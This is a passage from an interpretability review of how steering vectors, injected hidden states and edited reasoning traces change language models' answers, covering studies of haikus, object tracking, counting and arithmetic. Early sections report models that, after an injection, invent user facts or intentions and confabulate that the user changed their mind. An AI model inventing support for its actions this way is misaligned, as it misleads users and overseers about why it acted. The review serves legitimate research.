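| invents facts, values or intentions of the user | 108 | 4 |
| admits an obstacle, then dismisses it | 48 | 0 |
| argues fluently for the new action | 1 | 23 |
| hedges and re-evaluates much more | 0 | 29 |
| wavers between the actions | 4 | 32 |
| Total | 161 | 88 |

Invented support or a dismissed obstacle appears in 97% of the reversals towards a call and in 5% of those away from one. Because the rates differ so much with the direction of the push, rationalisation is unlikely to be a general response to an injected decision. The problems themselves probably explain the difference. Where the model had declined to call a tool, there was often no suitable one or a detail was missing, so a trace that ends in a call has to include something invented or ignore the obstacle. A doubt is enough to justify withholding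 a call. For example, when a push away from a call stopped Qwen3-4B from looking up a hair salon in Pleasanton, the trace included a doubt about whether the city name also needed a state.

The judges knew which response was steered and in which direction, and this could have made them more likely to see rationalisation. Their categories also describe only the text, so they can't distinguish an invented reason that led to the action from one that came after the action was decided.

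### An injected request

In both steering studies, each question has only two possible answers, so the model could plausibly have given the injected one without the edit. Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, injected content that the unedited model had no reason to produce. The recipient prompt is a request for a haiku about, for example, a cellphone, and the donor prompt is a request for one about a quark. Ou recorded the donor's hidden states at the last few prompt positions, removed a component that such states share, and added the remainder to the recipient's hidden states at the same positions over a range of layers. Ou applied the edit only while the model processed the prompt, but the altered positions remained in the cache and could still affect later tokens.

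The six models, including QwQ-32B, had 7 to 32 billion parameters. When asked to quote their request, they gave the injected topic in 47 of 48 combinations of model and topic pair. In the four models whose haikus Ou could score, 95 of 96 poems were about the injected topic. To check whether the injected content mattered, Ou measured the average probability of a topic's words during the answer in the smallest Qwen model. It was 0.84 when the injected states came from that topic and 0.05 when they came from another.

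In the traces, the models treated the injected topic as the user's own. When the prompt also contained a warning that named the true topic, only 3% of the answers returned to that topic alone. In 29% of 72 warned traces, one model explained the conflict by writing that the user had made a mistake or changed their mind. In the other 71%, it asserted the injected topic without such an explanation. Ou and a judge model agreed only moderately on which traces contained one (a kappa of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

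Ordinary steering did not reproduce the effect. Ou added a difference-of-means vector for the topic during generation, at several layers and strengths. Weak vectors did not change the topic, and those strong enough to change it made the model repeat itself. The failure to steer GPT-OSS 20B may therefore be due as much to the vector as to when that model settles on its answers.

To see how injected content reaches the output, Ou turned to a simpler task with a known circuit. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a few attention heads called name movers attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. Ou injected states from the same sentence with Alice in Mary's place. The heads still attended to "Mary", at 100% to 120% of their usual strength, but they wrote "Alice". They wrote neither name when Ou injected states from an unrelated task or made a random injection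 of equal size.

Induction heads, the copying heads in the rival explanation of the random-walk results, behaved the same way on repeated sequences of random tokens. After an injection from a different random sequence (the donor), their attention score stayed near normal, at 110% to 112%, and the model predicted the donor's token. The matched random injection cut the score to 30% of normal.

If a head's attention still favours "Mary" but its output is "Alice", the edit must have changed the values at the positions the head reads. The circuit then works as usual on the substituted content. This can happen without the model having stored a decision about the name beforehand. The same is true of the haiku results, since a model asked about cellphones would not already have decided to write about quarks.

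### An earlier decision or a new preference

The haiku experiment shows that flipping a model's answer with an injection before the reasoning does not prove that the model had already decided on an answer. Such an injection can control both the trace and the answer even when the unedited run had no tendency towards that answer. When an injection flips the answer to a yes-or-no question, the vector may have overwritten an answer the model had already settled on, created a preference where there was none, or biased the first sentences of a trace that then led to the new answer by itself.

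To find out whether a preference was already there, a researcher has to look at unedited runs, and can cut the trace off at successive points and force an answer at each. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) defines commitment as the earliest tested point after which the forced choice no longer changes. It separately records the first sentence that concludes in favour of the chosen action and has no later sentence naming another. Only 753 of 1,276 decisions had such a sentence. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) used the model's answer scores after each step and found that, in several families of reasoning models, the answer typically settled at a sharp boundary, often within one step and well before the end of the trace.

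Forcing the model to answer may itself cause it to compute an answer. Forced answers would still allow a useful comparison that neither steering study made. Researchers could sort the questions by whether the answer forced at the start already matches the final one, then steer both groups. If steering works by overwriting a settled answer, it should need more strength in the group where the answers match. If it works mainly on undecided cases, as the lengths of the tool-call traces suggest it might, then in most flips steering created a preference the model did not yet have.

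Removal is a more direct test of whether the model uses what the probe reads. At the colon, the experimenter would set the component along $w$ to its average value and leave the rest of the run unedited. If the reasoning depends on an answer stored there, the final answers should change on many questions. No change would mean that the model doesn't need the stored answer, perhaps because it can work it out again from the question. Ou ran a removal test of this kind on the topic of the haiku. Blocking all attention to the word for the true topic made every run without injection lose its topic, while blocking an equal amount of attention elsewhere did no harm. In runs with injection, blocking attention to that word changed nothing.

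How much of the effect passes through the text is a separate measurement. Let $R(v, T)$ be the rate of the steered answer, where $v$ is 1 if the vector is active while the model reads the trace and answers, and 0 if it isn't. $T_0$ is the trace from an unedited run and $T_1$ the trace from a steered one. Then

$$\text{direct} = R(1, T_0) - R(0, T_0), \qquad \text{indirect} = R(0, T_1) - R(0, T_0)$$

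Suppose, with invented figures, that the steered answer appears in 5% of unedited runs, 15% of runs with the vector and the original trace, and 60% of runs with the steered trace but no vector. The direct effect is 10 points and the indirect effect is 55, so the vector changes the answer mainly by changing the reasoning text. Measuring the indirect effect requires the model to reprocess the steered trace as plain text, because a cache saved from the steered run would still contain the edited states.

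*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) estimated both effects for hints placed in a prompt and found that the trace can carry part of a hint's influence even when it never mentions the hint. In *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), Yang, Meier and colleagues made similar comparisons for steering a model's tendency to refuse requests. The effect was largest when the model wrote a new trace while being steered.

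A large indirect effect would show that the reasoning text helps cause the answer, even if a probe can predict the answer before the text begins. A large direct effect would be harder to interpret if the vector stayed on until the answer, as it did in the yes-or-no experiments. Two results together would give the strongest evidence that the answer was decided in advance. First, a vector applied only at the colon, and no larger than the natural gap between yes and no states, would flip the answer while the old trace stayed in place. Second, removing the same component would change answers in unedited runs.

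## Transplanted states that later reasoning undoes

An injected decision can last through a whole trace, as the haiku topics did. But a model that reasons in writing can return to its prompt and work out the answer again, in which case the injected state may not affect the answer. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, applied the same edit both when asking for an immediate answer and when letting the model reason first.

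### A two-swap history, step by step

In their object-tracking task, each prompt puts three to five objects in named locations and then lists swaps, such as "Swap the objects in B and C." Gemma 4 26B has to give one object's final location. When it answers immediately, it is always right after one swap. It correctly places an object moved by the last swap 88% to 94% of the time after two swaps, but only 40% to 75% of the time after three or four.

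The donor and recipient are two-swap histories that differ only in the first swap. The example below is invented and uses the task's wording.

| Line of the history | Recipient: contents of A, B, C | Donor: contents of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Start | red, blue, green | red, blue, green |
| First swap | A and B: blue, red, green | A and C: green, blue, red |
| Second swap, B and C in both | blue, green, red | green, red, blue |

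Red ends up in C in the recipient's history and in B in the donor's. From layer 8 upwards, the experimenters replace the recipient's hidden states on the second-swap line (12 or 13 tokens) with the donor's. This line has the same words in both histories, so the states differ only because the first swap was different. If the immediate answer depends on these states, it should now be B.

The transplanted line has to be identical in the donor and recipient histories. Dai and Fan discarded a design in which the histories differed in the last swap and the transplant covered that swap's line. All 144 affected objects moved to the donor's locations, but when asked what the last swap had been, the model named the donor's pair in all 48 histories. The edit had therefore replaced the instruction as well as its result. In the final design, the model still named the recipient's real first swap every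 time, even with the donor's pair among the options.

The next table shows how often the model gave the donor's location for an object whose location differed between the histories. The sham edit is a self-patch. Copying the donor's whole cache, including the first swap, which differs between the histories, gives a ceiling.

| Objects | Donor's first swap | Transplant | Sham edit | Whole cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
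| 3 | a different pair | 56% | 16% | 71% |
| 3 | no effect | 59% | 33% | 78% |
| 4 | a different pair | 29% | 13% | 65% |
| 4 | no effect | 47% | 39% | 92% |
| 5 | a different pair | 28% | 13% | 76% |
| 5 | no effect | 44% | 32% | 91% |

The transplant added between 8 and 40 percentage points to the sham rate, so it was only partly effective even without reasoning. The sham rates presumably reflect the model's own tracking errors. They are highest where the donor's first swap has no effect, because a model that fails to track the first swap then gives the donor's answer even without the transplant. The edit also did some wider damage, since the edited model answered correctly in 36 to 44 of 48 cases when the prompt stated the current locations, compared with all 48 without the edit.

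Dai and Fan took 40 histories in which the transplant had made the model place an object at the donor's location. They repeated the edit, this time letting the model reason before answering. One reply ran out of tokens. In 38 of the other 39, the model gave the object's true location.

In the traces, the model restated the starting locations and applied both swaps in order. In the example, it would write that red starts in A, moves to B in the first swap, and moves to C in the second. It would then answer C, although its immediate answer under the same edit was B.

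The donor's states were still in the cache, so the reasoning did not remove the edit. But the starting locations and the first swap were on unedited lines, and the model could still read the words of the second swap. Once it had written that red was in B after the first swap, it could get red's location from its own text.

Edited runs produced longer traces, with 203 tokens compared with 135 for three objects and 210 compared with 165 for four. If the extra tokens contain checks or restarts, the transplanted state still influenced the reasoning even though it no longer changed the answer. The problems were also easy for the reasoning model, which solved every unedited and sham-edited version. The result shows that reasoning can rebuild the outcome of two swaps, but it may not be able to rebuild a state that takes much more work to compute.

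### Identical items leave no record

Dai and Fan had developed this transplant for a counting task, in which the model reads a row of identical items and says how many there are. They replaced the states of the last eight to twelve items with those from a row of a different length, then added more items. Suppose the original row has 20 items, the donor row has 30, and they add five to the original. The model should answer 35 if it continues from the transplanted count and 25 if it counts the items in the text.

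With gpt-oss-20b, the answer matched the donor's count plus the added items in 10 of 13 cases. Gemma 4 26B's answer matched in 9 of 20 cases, and gpt-oss-120b's in 7 of 18. Sham edits and donors with the same count changed nothing. In gpt-oss-20b, transplanting one, two or four items had no effect, so the model doesn't carry the count forward in a single position.

Copying the donor's keys and values also had no effect, although it worked in the filler-token experiments. Mismatched positions are probably the reason. Keys encode a token's position in the sequence, and two rows of different lengths end at different positions, whereas the filler-token pairs had equal numbers of dots. When Dai and Fan recomputed the keys and values from the donor's states at the recipient's positions, the count transferred.

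They argue that reasoning can't repair a count as it repaired the object locations. The model can find the line that a note like "red is in B after the first swap" refers to again, but it can't do this for "there are 20 items so far", because nothing distinguishes the 20th item from the 21st.

Their evidence for this comes from how far models can count and track objects with and without reasoning. A model's counting capacity is the largest number of items it usually counts exactly. Across 77 models that can run either way, the median change in counting capacity with reasoning was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many tokens. In object tracking, reasoning let 12 of 13 models handle more swaps, with a median increase of 4.6 times.

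Individual models differed widely from the medians. Reasoning raised counting capacity by 64% and 113% in the two gpt-oss models and lowered it by 40% in Gemma 4 26B. The gpt-oss models recounted the row with regular subtotals. The text also contains every item, so a model that numbered them one by one could recover a small count. Repeating the counting transplant with reasoning switched on would test the argument directly. If the argument is right, the donor's count should survive more often than the donor's object locations did, especially in Gemma.

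### Skipped and repeated records

In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied how models count items they can tell apart. They scattered up to ten records, each giving a city and a score, through a passage of about 10,000 tokens. Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 E4B listed the records in their traces and then gave the total. For the transplant, the team used traces in which the models did not number the records.

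Suppose the model has just listed the third record. The experimenters replace its states at that position, at one layer, with those it has when it lists the fourth. The text still ends with the third record, so a model that relies on the text should list the fourth next. Qwen instead skipped a record in 24 of 30 trials, and Gemma in 21 of 30. With a self-patch, Qwen skipped a record in none of 30 trials, and Gemma in 2 of 30.

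After skipping a record, the models nearly always continued from the new place (24 of 24 and 20 of 21 cases). They did not immediately go back for the skipped record, although it was still in the passage and missing from the list. They might have done so later, but the experimenters stopped each run after 96 tokens, a limit that every Qwen run reached. If the models never went back, the total should be one too low. Once a trace was complete, erasing the model's states for the records in the passage left accuracy unchanged at 97% in Qwen and 70% in Gemma, while erasing its states for the trace cut accuracy to 1% and 15%.

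Moving the states in the other direction made the models repeat the record they had just listed, in 29 of 30 trials for Qwen and 22 of 30 for Gemma. Gemma then continued correctly in 18 of those 22 trials, but Qwen did so in only 5 of its 29. Shan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a repeated record leads Qwen to recheck its list or start again.

Another of their experiments fits this suggestion. When Qwen had its thinking mode off and was told to list the records as bullet points, it repeated a record just as often and then carried on correctly in 22 of 29 cases. The format of the lists also differed, so the thinking mode may not be the only reason. But unlike a skipped record, which leaves no trace in the list, a repetition is visible in the text, where the model can detect it.

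The transplanted states need not contain a count. They encode the city the model has just listed, so the model could instead find that city in the passage and take the next record. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that their patch transfers a record's content together with the model's progress through the list.

They added a stricter control in a small four-layer transformer they trained from scratch. This model listed every occurrence of three target characters in a 256-character string and then gave the total. After a transplant from a neighbouring place in the list, the next character matched the donor's continuation in 45.0% of cases, against 6.7% after a self-patch. The difference is 38.3 percentage points (95% interval 10.0 to 66.0).

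Some of that gain could come from disturbing the model, which a self-patch doesn't do. In a random control, which disturbs the model without using anything from the donor, 29.0% of cases matched. The transplant matched 16.0 points more often than this control, with an interval of 4.2 to 29.0. More than half of the gain over self-patching therefore also appears in the random control.

The high rate with random changes is unsurprising because the list contains only three different characters, so a model that has lost its place will name the right one about a third of the time. The 16 points are the better estimate of what the donor's content adds, but they rest on only eight input strings. A chance match is much less likely in the large models, which chose among ten cities, although a random control would be useful there too.

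### Carries that would not transfer

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tried to transfer a carry in written addition, using two versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. One had only learned from example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and the other had completed all its training, including reinforcement learning. Probes could read the carries from both about equally well.

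A patch passed the test only if it changed the answer exactly as moving the carry would. Suppose the recipient problem is 1,341 + 2,425 = 3,766 and the donor problem is 1,347 + 2,425 = 3,772. The units column passes no carry to the tens column in the recipient, but passes a 1 in the donor. If only that carry is transplanted, the recipient's answer should become 3,776, which is wrong for both problems. A patch that produces the donor's answer, 3,772, would fail, as would one that changes the right digit but also changes another.

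Dalton tried three methods. The first, steering along the probe's direction, did not control the carry. The second learned from 1,024 training pairs which subspace of a hidden state to swap. On 64 new pairs, the swap gave the predicted answer in 1.6% of cases in the earlier version of the model and 12.5% in the final one. The third replaced the full layer-27 states of the eight tokens just before the column's calculation. It never gave the predicted answer on 64 pairs, though the true success rate could still be as high as about 5% with a sample of that size.

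The model may have taken the carry from the unedited lower layers or from the written steps. Having more than one possible source also makes it harder to test whether any one of them is necessary. When Dalton blocked the model's attention to the statement that uses a carry, the digit in that column changed about as often as when a random statement was blocked. Also blocking the previous statement, where the model had worked out the carry, changed the digit more often than blocking a random pair did, but this difference was clear only in the final version. Even there, blocking both statements also changed other digits and kept some runs from finishing.

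From these failures, Dalton concludes only that the tested directions and patches did not reliably control the carry. The model might spread the carry over many positions or encode it in a form that these methods can't isolate. The edits might also have been in the wrong place, the learned swap might have been poorly trained, or the model might not use a carry in the textbook sense. The results can't distinguish these possibilities. The same methods might work with other settings. The study covers one family of models, and it tested these transfers only on addition.

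### Errors written into the trace

Experimenters can also change the reasoning text. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* took traces that led to correct answers, altered one step, removed everything after it and let the model continue. Unlike a hidden-state edit, this leaves the model no correct version of that step to reread. To recover, it has to work from the question or earlier steps, or recognize that the altered step may be wrong.

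In Gemma 2 9B, recovery was least common after early edits. The final answer was wrong in 33.5% of cases when the altered step was a quarter of the way through the trace, 27.4% at the midpoint and 22.5% at three quarters. Errors propagated more often when more steps remained, in 19.7% of cases with one or two steps left and 41.0% with nine or more. Later steps could build on the mistake, though they might also have given the model more chances to notice it. Position and the number of remaining steps are hard to separate, and harder problems may also have longer traces.

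Task difficulty made a larger difference. The table shows how often an altered step led to a wrong answer, with the model's normal accuracy in brackets. BBH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Task | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.9% (86.5%) | 12.4% (55.3%) | 5.1% (38.5%) |
| MMLU | 22.3% (74.8%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 2.7% (52.4%) |
| BBH | 40.9% (57.9%) | 65.5% (40.1%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

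The main experiment changed numbers or operators only in GSM8K traces and used other kinds of edit on the other tasks. A follow-up changed numbers or operators in a BBH arithmetic task, where Gemma's error rate was 64.5%, about 16 times its rate on GSM8K. On the same BBH task, edits that asserted a wrong conclusion in words led to a wrong answer only 18.6% of the time. So recovery depends on both difficulty and whether the error goes directly into the calculation.

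The DeepSeek model, which was trained on the traces of a reasoning model, recovered much more often than expected from its normal accuracy. This may be partly because the study kept only those DeepSeek traces that had at least four steps after the thinking section.

The BBH rates are probably too high. Two people checked a sample of the labels and found that some answers counted as wrong had ignored the error. In a random sample, they put propagation on BBH at 24%, compared with the study's 44% for the same cases. They put it at 15% on MMLU and 0% on GSM8K, so the order of the tasks stayed the same. How the models recovered is much less certain. The share classed as silently ignoring the error, rather than openly correcting it, ranged from 4% to 89% depending on the instructions given to the model that sorted the traces.

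Any interruption might cause the model to fail on a hard problem, so a wrong answer after an edit doesn't always mean that the model adopted the error. The study does offer some evidence of adoption, since continuations that ended in a wrong answer repeated more of the inserted words than those that ignored the error. Replacing a step with a harmless rewording would show how many failures come from the interruption alone.

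If difficulty has the same effect on injected states, reasoning should undo the object-tracking transplant less reliably as the histories get longer. Repeating the transplant on histories that Gemma 4 26B sometimes gets wrong even with reasoning would test this.

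## Whether a successful injection shows a functional role

An injection shows what happens in an edited run, but a functional role is something a representation has in unedited runs. Getting from one to the other takes an argument. Suppose an experimenter inserts a representation of some content, such as the meaning of "attack" in Mystery Blocksworld, and the model's answers change as expected. The content has a functional role if five premises hold:

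1. The injection changes only the intended content.
2. The effect depends on that content.
3. The effect travels by the route the model normally uses.
4. Unedited runs contain the same content and use it.
5. That use helps to solve the task.

Evidence for one premise may not establish the others. In the Blocksworld study, for example, the shuffled control is evidence that the effect depends on the content, but not that unedited runs rely on that content.

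### States the model would not produce by itself

The hidden states that occur in normal runs fill only a small part of the possible space. Suppose a model encodes temperature in two dimensions, with cold at (−1, 0), mild at (0, 1), hot at (1, 0) and all other temperatures on the half-circle through these points. Moving the cold state halfway towards the hot one in a straight line gives (0, 0), a state that no temperature produces. The later layers never received this state in training, so their response to it may reveal little about how they process normal states. Refined representations can have the same problem because they are averages, and the average of the cold and hot states is also (0, 0).

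In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that three common methods produce edited states that are further from natural states than natural states are from one another. One method patches along the average difference between two groups of states, and another edits the features of a sparse autoencoder. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), trains a direction or subspace so that swapping it between runs produces a desired output. Methods of this kind can still have high success rates, so success doesn't show that the edited states were normal.

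One warning sign is an edit much larger than the model's natural changes. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) compares steering vectors with the natural change in a hidden state between source and target inputs. In two selected settings, the vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural change in a Qwen model and 26 times as long in a Llama model. They produced 54% and 82%, respectively, of the effect of patching all remaining layers. Vectors of natural length did very little. Replacing the state at one layer with the real target state also produced less than 2% of that effect, so the successful vectors can't have worked by recreating that state.

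An unusual state is harmless if it differs from a normal one only in directions that no later layer uses, because the output stays the same. Experimenters can also keep their edits closer to normal states. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes a method that follows a curved surface fitted to the model's own states, which in the temperature example would mean going round the half-circle. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) compares straight and curved paths on predictions of numbers drawn from a distribution. Steering in a straight line gave predictions that no longer had the shape of the target distribution, while steering along the curve kept them much closer to it.

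Copying a complete state from a real run avoids unusual vectors, but the copied state can still be unusual in the recipient's context. In the latent-state swaps, a thought that holds 31 may follow inputs that give 13. An experimenter needs this conflict to see which value the answer follows, but a model may treat a value differently when it conflicts with the context than when it agrees.

### A changed answer, a better answer and a predicted answer

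An experiment shows more convincingly that the injected content matters if it counts only the predicted answer as a success, rather than any changed answer. For example, −2 + 3 × −4 equals −14. If an edit turns the model's representation of the 3 into an 8, the answer should become −34. With whole numbers from −9 to 9, expressions of this form have results between −90 and 90. Only −34 matches the prediction, but any of the 180 whole numbers in that range other than −14 would count as a changed answer, including those a damaged model gives at random.

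An increase in accuracy lies between these two. Damage rarely corrects a calculation, but an edit can raise accuracy without supplying the intended content. In the GSM8K experiment, for instance, most of the successful patches led the model to write out its working.

A predicted answer is most informative when it is wrong for both the donor's problem and the recipient's, as in Dalton's carry test. To produce that answer, the model has to combine the inserted content with the rest of the recipient's problem.

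McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, meet this standard without a donor run. They treat a representation as a sum of parts, each of which joins an element to its position. For a list of three letters:

$$E(Q, M, Z) = T(\text{first}, Q) + T(\text{second}, M) + T(\text{third}, Z)$$

Each part is computed from a vector $f$ for the element and a vector $r$ for the position. The tensor product $f \otimes r$ multiplies every number in one by every number in the other, and a matrix $W$ maps the result to the size of the model's hidden states, so $T(r, f) = W(f \otimes r)$. To change the last letter from Z to U, the experimenters subtract $T(\text{third}, Z)$ and add $T(\text{third}, U)$.

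These vectors were learned by approximating the hidden states of GPT-OSS-20B, with no reward for successful edits. The vector for "8 as the second number" is the same whatever the other numbers are, so it can't contain the answer, −34. The model has to compute that from the edited representation.

| Edit to GPT-OSS-20B's representations | Predicted output |
|---|---|
| Change one number in an arithmetic expression | 97.8% |
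| Swap two numbers in an arithmetic expression | 97.8% |
| Change which function a program calls | 95% |
| Move a letter from one list to another in a program | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from a sentence's object to its subject | 98.0% |
| Move a relative clause in the same way | 95.8% |
| Move a prepositional phrase in the same way | 89.2% |
| Average over all 31 kinds of edit | 90.3% |

Most of the edits in the table did better than the overall average, so some of the others must have done noticeably worse. Even so, few experiments on reasoning traces come close to these rates. The edits also passed a stricter control on two of the language tasks. Edits that followed sentence structure usually worked, while those that followed only word order had low accuracy.

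The comparison with reasoning traces has limits. McCoy and colleagues edited the representation of the question itself, whereas the trace experiments try to transfer something the model has worked out. They also edited every token and layer where their formula predicted a difference, which is closer to rewriting the question than to changing one state. When they edited only the token concerned, changing an element still worked almost as well, but changing its position in the structure worked much less often. Information about structure therefore seems to be spread over many tokens, so patching a single one could miss it.

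### A route that normal runs do not use

An edit can produce exactly the predicted answer and still act through a part of the network that normally does nothing. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input $x$ to its output $y$ through three hidden units:

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

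The third unit does the copying. The first holds $x$ but does not affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

Suppose the recipient's input is 1 and the donor's is 5, so their hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). The experimenter patches along the direction halfway between the first two units, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. This adds (2, 2, 0) to the recipient's state, which becomes (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the donor's answer, although the third unit, which normally copies the input to the output, still holds 1. The patch used the difference between the runs in the first unit, which has no effect on the output, to change the second unit, which normally stays constant.

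They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, using sentences like the one about Mary and John in Ou's experiments. The right answer is "Mary". The donor sentence had the two names in the opposite order, and a successful patch would make the model answer "John". The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name. The MLP is the part of a layer that processes each position separately.

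| What the experimenters patched | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation in layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| A direction in it learned with DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of that direction that affects the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole hidden state after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| A direction in it learned with DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Makelov and colleagues found that patching the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right answer, while patching one direction within it removed almost half of that preference. Most of the second effect disappeared when they left out the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero. They conclude that patching the single direction created a signal the MLP doesn't normally carry.

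In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute both the evidence and the word "illusion". The model gets 91.6% of these sentences right, and they regard a flip rate of at most 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share such a signal, so a component that removes half of the preference matters even if it rarely flips the answer by itself.

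Wu and colleagues also apply the check for dormant routes to the third unit of the small network, which does the copying. When they keep only the part of its direction that affects the output, patching 5 into 1 gives 1.8, so the check would reject the real route too.

That result depends on the length of the remaining part, which is shorter than the original direction. Wu and colleagues use it at its reduced length. Restoring it to length 1 first gives an output of 5, so the third unit passes. But the misleading direction then also gives 5 and passes, while at the reduced length it gives 2.6 and fails. The check therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network at either length. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial here, because rotating the hidden units can swap the two directions' roles. They argue that in a real model such a rotation would have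 to mix separate components.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a more general account. They prove that if an experimenter splits a state into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole:

$$\text{effect}_{\text{whole}} \approx \text{effect}_{\text{part}} + \text{effect}_{\text{rest}}$$

A part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. In GPT-2's MLP, the whole had an effect of −8% and the learned direction had an effect of 46.7%, so the rest should have an effect of about −55%. Both effects occur together in a normal run.

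Training can pick out such a part because it rewards a large effect. On movie reviews, a direction that Tanyel and Ayvaz trained with the usual DAS objective moved Qwen2.5-0.5B's answer three times as far as replacing the whole state just before the output. Most of this excess disappeared when they instead trained directions to match the effect of replacing the whole input, and they repeated this result in fourteen models. Outperforming a whole-state patch therefore doesn't make a learned edit stronger evidence about the model. An edit that does so can still have found something real. In GPT-2, the direction learned in the full hidden state also had a larger effect than replacing the whole state, and Makelov and colleagues supported it with separate tests of the mechanism.

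Most injections into reasoning traces avoid this bias because they use averages or complete states, which weren't trained to have a large effect, but gradient steps on continuous thoughts are still subject to it.

### Redundant copies and compensation

A model can also be using a representation even if removing it changes nothing. Suppose a model holds two copies, A and B, of an intermediate value. The table compares a model that needs only one copy with a model that needs both.

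| What the later computation needs | Insert A into a run with neither copy | Remove A from a run with both |
|---|---|---|
| Either copy | The answer recovers, so A is sufficient | The answer survives, so A is not necessary |
| Both copies | The answer stays wrong, so A is not sufficient | The answer fails, so A is necessary |

When either copy is enough to produce the answer, removing one at a time makes both look dispensable, even though the model would lose the answer without both. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) notes that searches that work by disrupting the model miss components that are redundant in this way. One remedy is to remove the main components first and then measure how much more damage each further removal does.

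Compensation is a different problem, in which a component that normally contributes little may contribute more after the experimenter removes another. Suppose one attention head adds 4 to the score of the right answer and a second adds 1. If the second adds 4 after the experimenter removes the first, the total score falls only from 5 to 4, and the first head appears to have contributed 1 instead of 4.

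In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that disabling one attention layer in models recalling facts increased the effect of another. They ask whether researchers should then credit the layer that has the effect in the intact model or the layers that take over. A claim about functional role should credit the layer that has the effect in the intact model, but disabling that layer fails to measure its contribution there.

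Compensation is rarely complete. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied single attention heads on a much broader range of text and called the process imperfect and noisy. How much the later layers compensated varied from head to head, so experimenters can't correct for it by scaling up every measured effect by the same factor.

A null result doesn't prove that a representation is unused. It is more informative if the experimenters have disabled all known copies of the representation together and shown that the same kind of edit works elsewhere in the model. They also need to check that the edit lasted, because later reasoning can restore the original content, as it did after the object-tracking transplants.

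### Tools that alter the mechanism they measure

In the studies of compensation, the model reaches much the same output by another internal path. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, a Brown University study, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) argue that an edit can also change whether the model relies on its written reasoning at all.

In one experiment, GPT-OSS-20B added three-digit numbers in a fixed format, writing traces such as "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541". In this example, the experimenters would change the second 511 to 611 and check whether the model's next number was 641. Averaged over all the steps tested, the model gave the number that followed from the edit 39.3% of the time.

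At one step, the model only had to copy the final sum, and it gave the original number about half the time. Kang and colleagues infer that in those cases it had already determined the answer independently of the trace. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the model could have recomputed the sum from earlier, unedited steps.

They then tested whether the edit had changed where the model got its information. For one addition step, they recorded attention weights from unedited runs on other problems and imposed them on the edited runs. This forced the model to take information from the usual positions.

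| Attention weights during the edited run | Answers that followed the edit |
|---|---|
| Free to change | 21.1% |
| Fixed to those of other edited runs | 14.7% |
| Fixed to those of unedited runs | 73.3% |

The middle row is a control, showing that fixing the weights doesn't by itself make the model follow the edit. The result suggests that the model often uses the written number in unedited runs but attends to it less when an edit makes it conflict with the rest of the calculation. If so, an ordinary edit would greatly understate how much the model relies on that step.

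Patching the changed number's hidden state at layers 5 to 19 usually made the answer follow the edit, but patching at earlier or later layers usually didn't. Kang and colleagues suggest that the early layers detect the inconsistency and later ones adapt to it, so a patch at the middle layers comes too late for the model to adjust. After layer 19, the position that produces the answer may already have received the original number.

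The correction is also an intervention. It imposes attention weights, which removes flexibility that the model has in normal runs. The 73.3% comes from a single step of an easy task, and a few other steps showed a similar but mostly weaker pattern. The experiment gives a reason to distrust a low success rate, but it doesn't measure how often unedited runs use the step.

Kang and colleagues conclude more broadly that a component may not have one fixed causal contribution that an experimenter can measure from outside. A narrower reading is that its contribution depends on conditions, such as whether other sources agree with it. Experimenters can still measure it under several conditions and say which resemble an ordinary run.

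### Information, use and misrepresentation

A component may reliably influence the answer without representing anything. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding has proposed three criteria for representation in language models: a component must carry information about a property, the model must use that information, and the component must be able to misrepresent the property.

Probes and injections can help test whether a hidden state that supposedly represents "attack" as picking up a block meets the first two criteria. The misrepresentation criterion requires that the state could be wrong. For example, it might encode stacking when the rules say that "attack" means picking up, and the model would then plan as though attacking an object stacked it on another.

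The last criterion excludes many causes that only affect performance. A state that makes the model write longer solutions may raise accuracy, but it can't misrepresent what "attack" means. Swaps that produce the donor's answer come closer to meeting the criterion, because the model computes with the donor's value even though it is false for the recipient.

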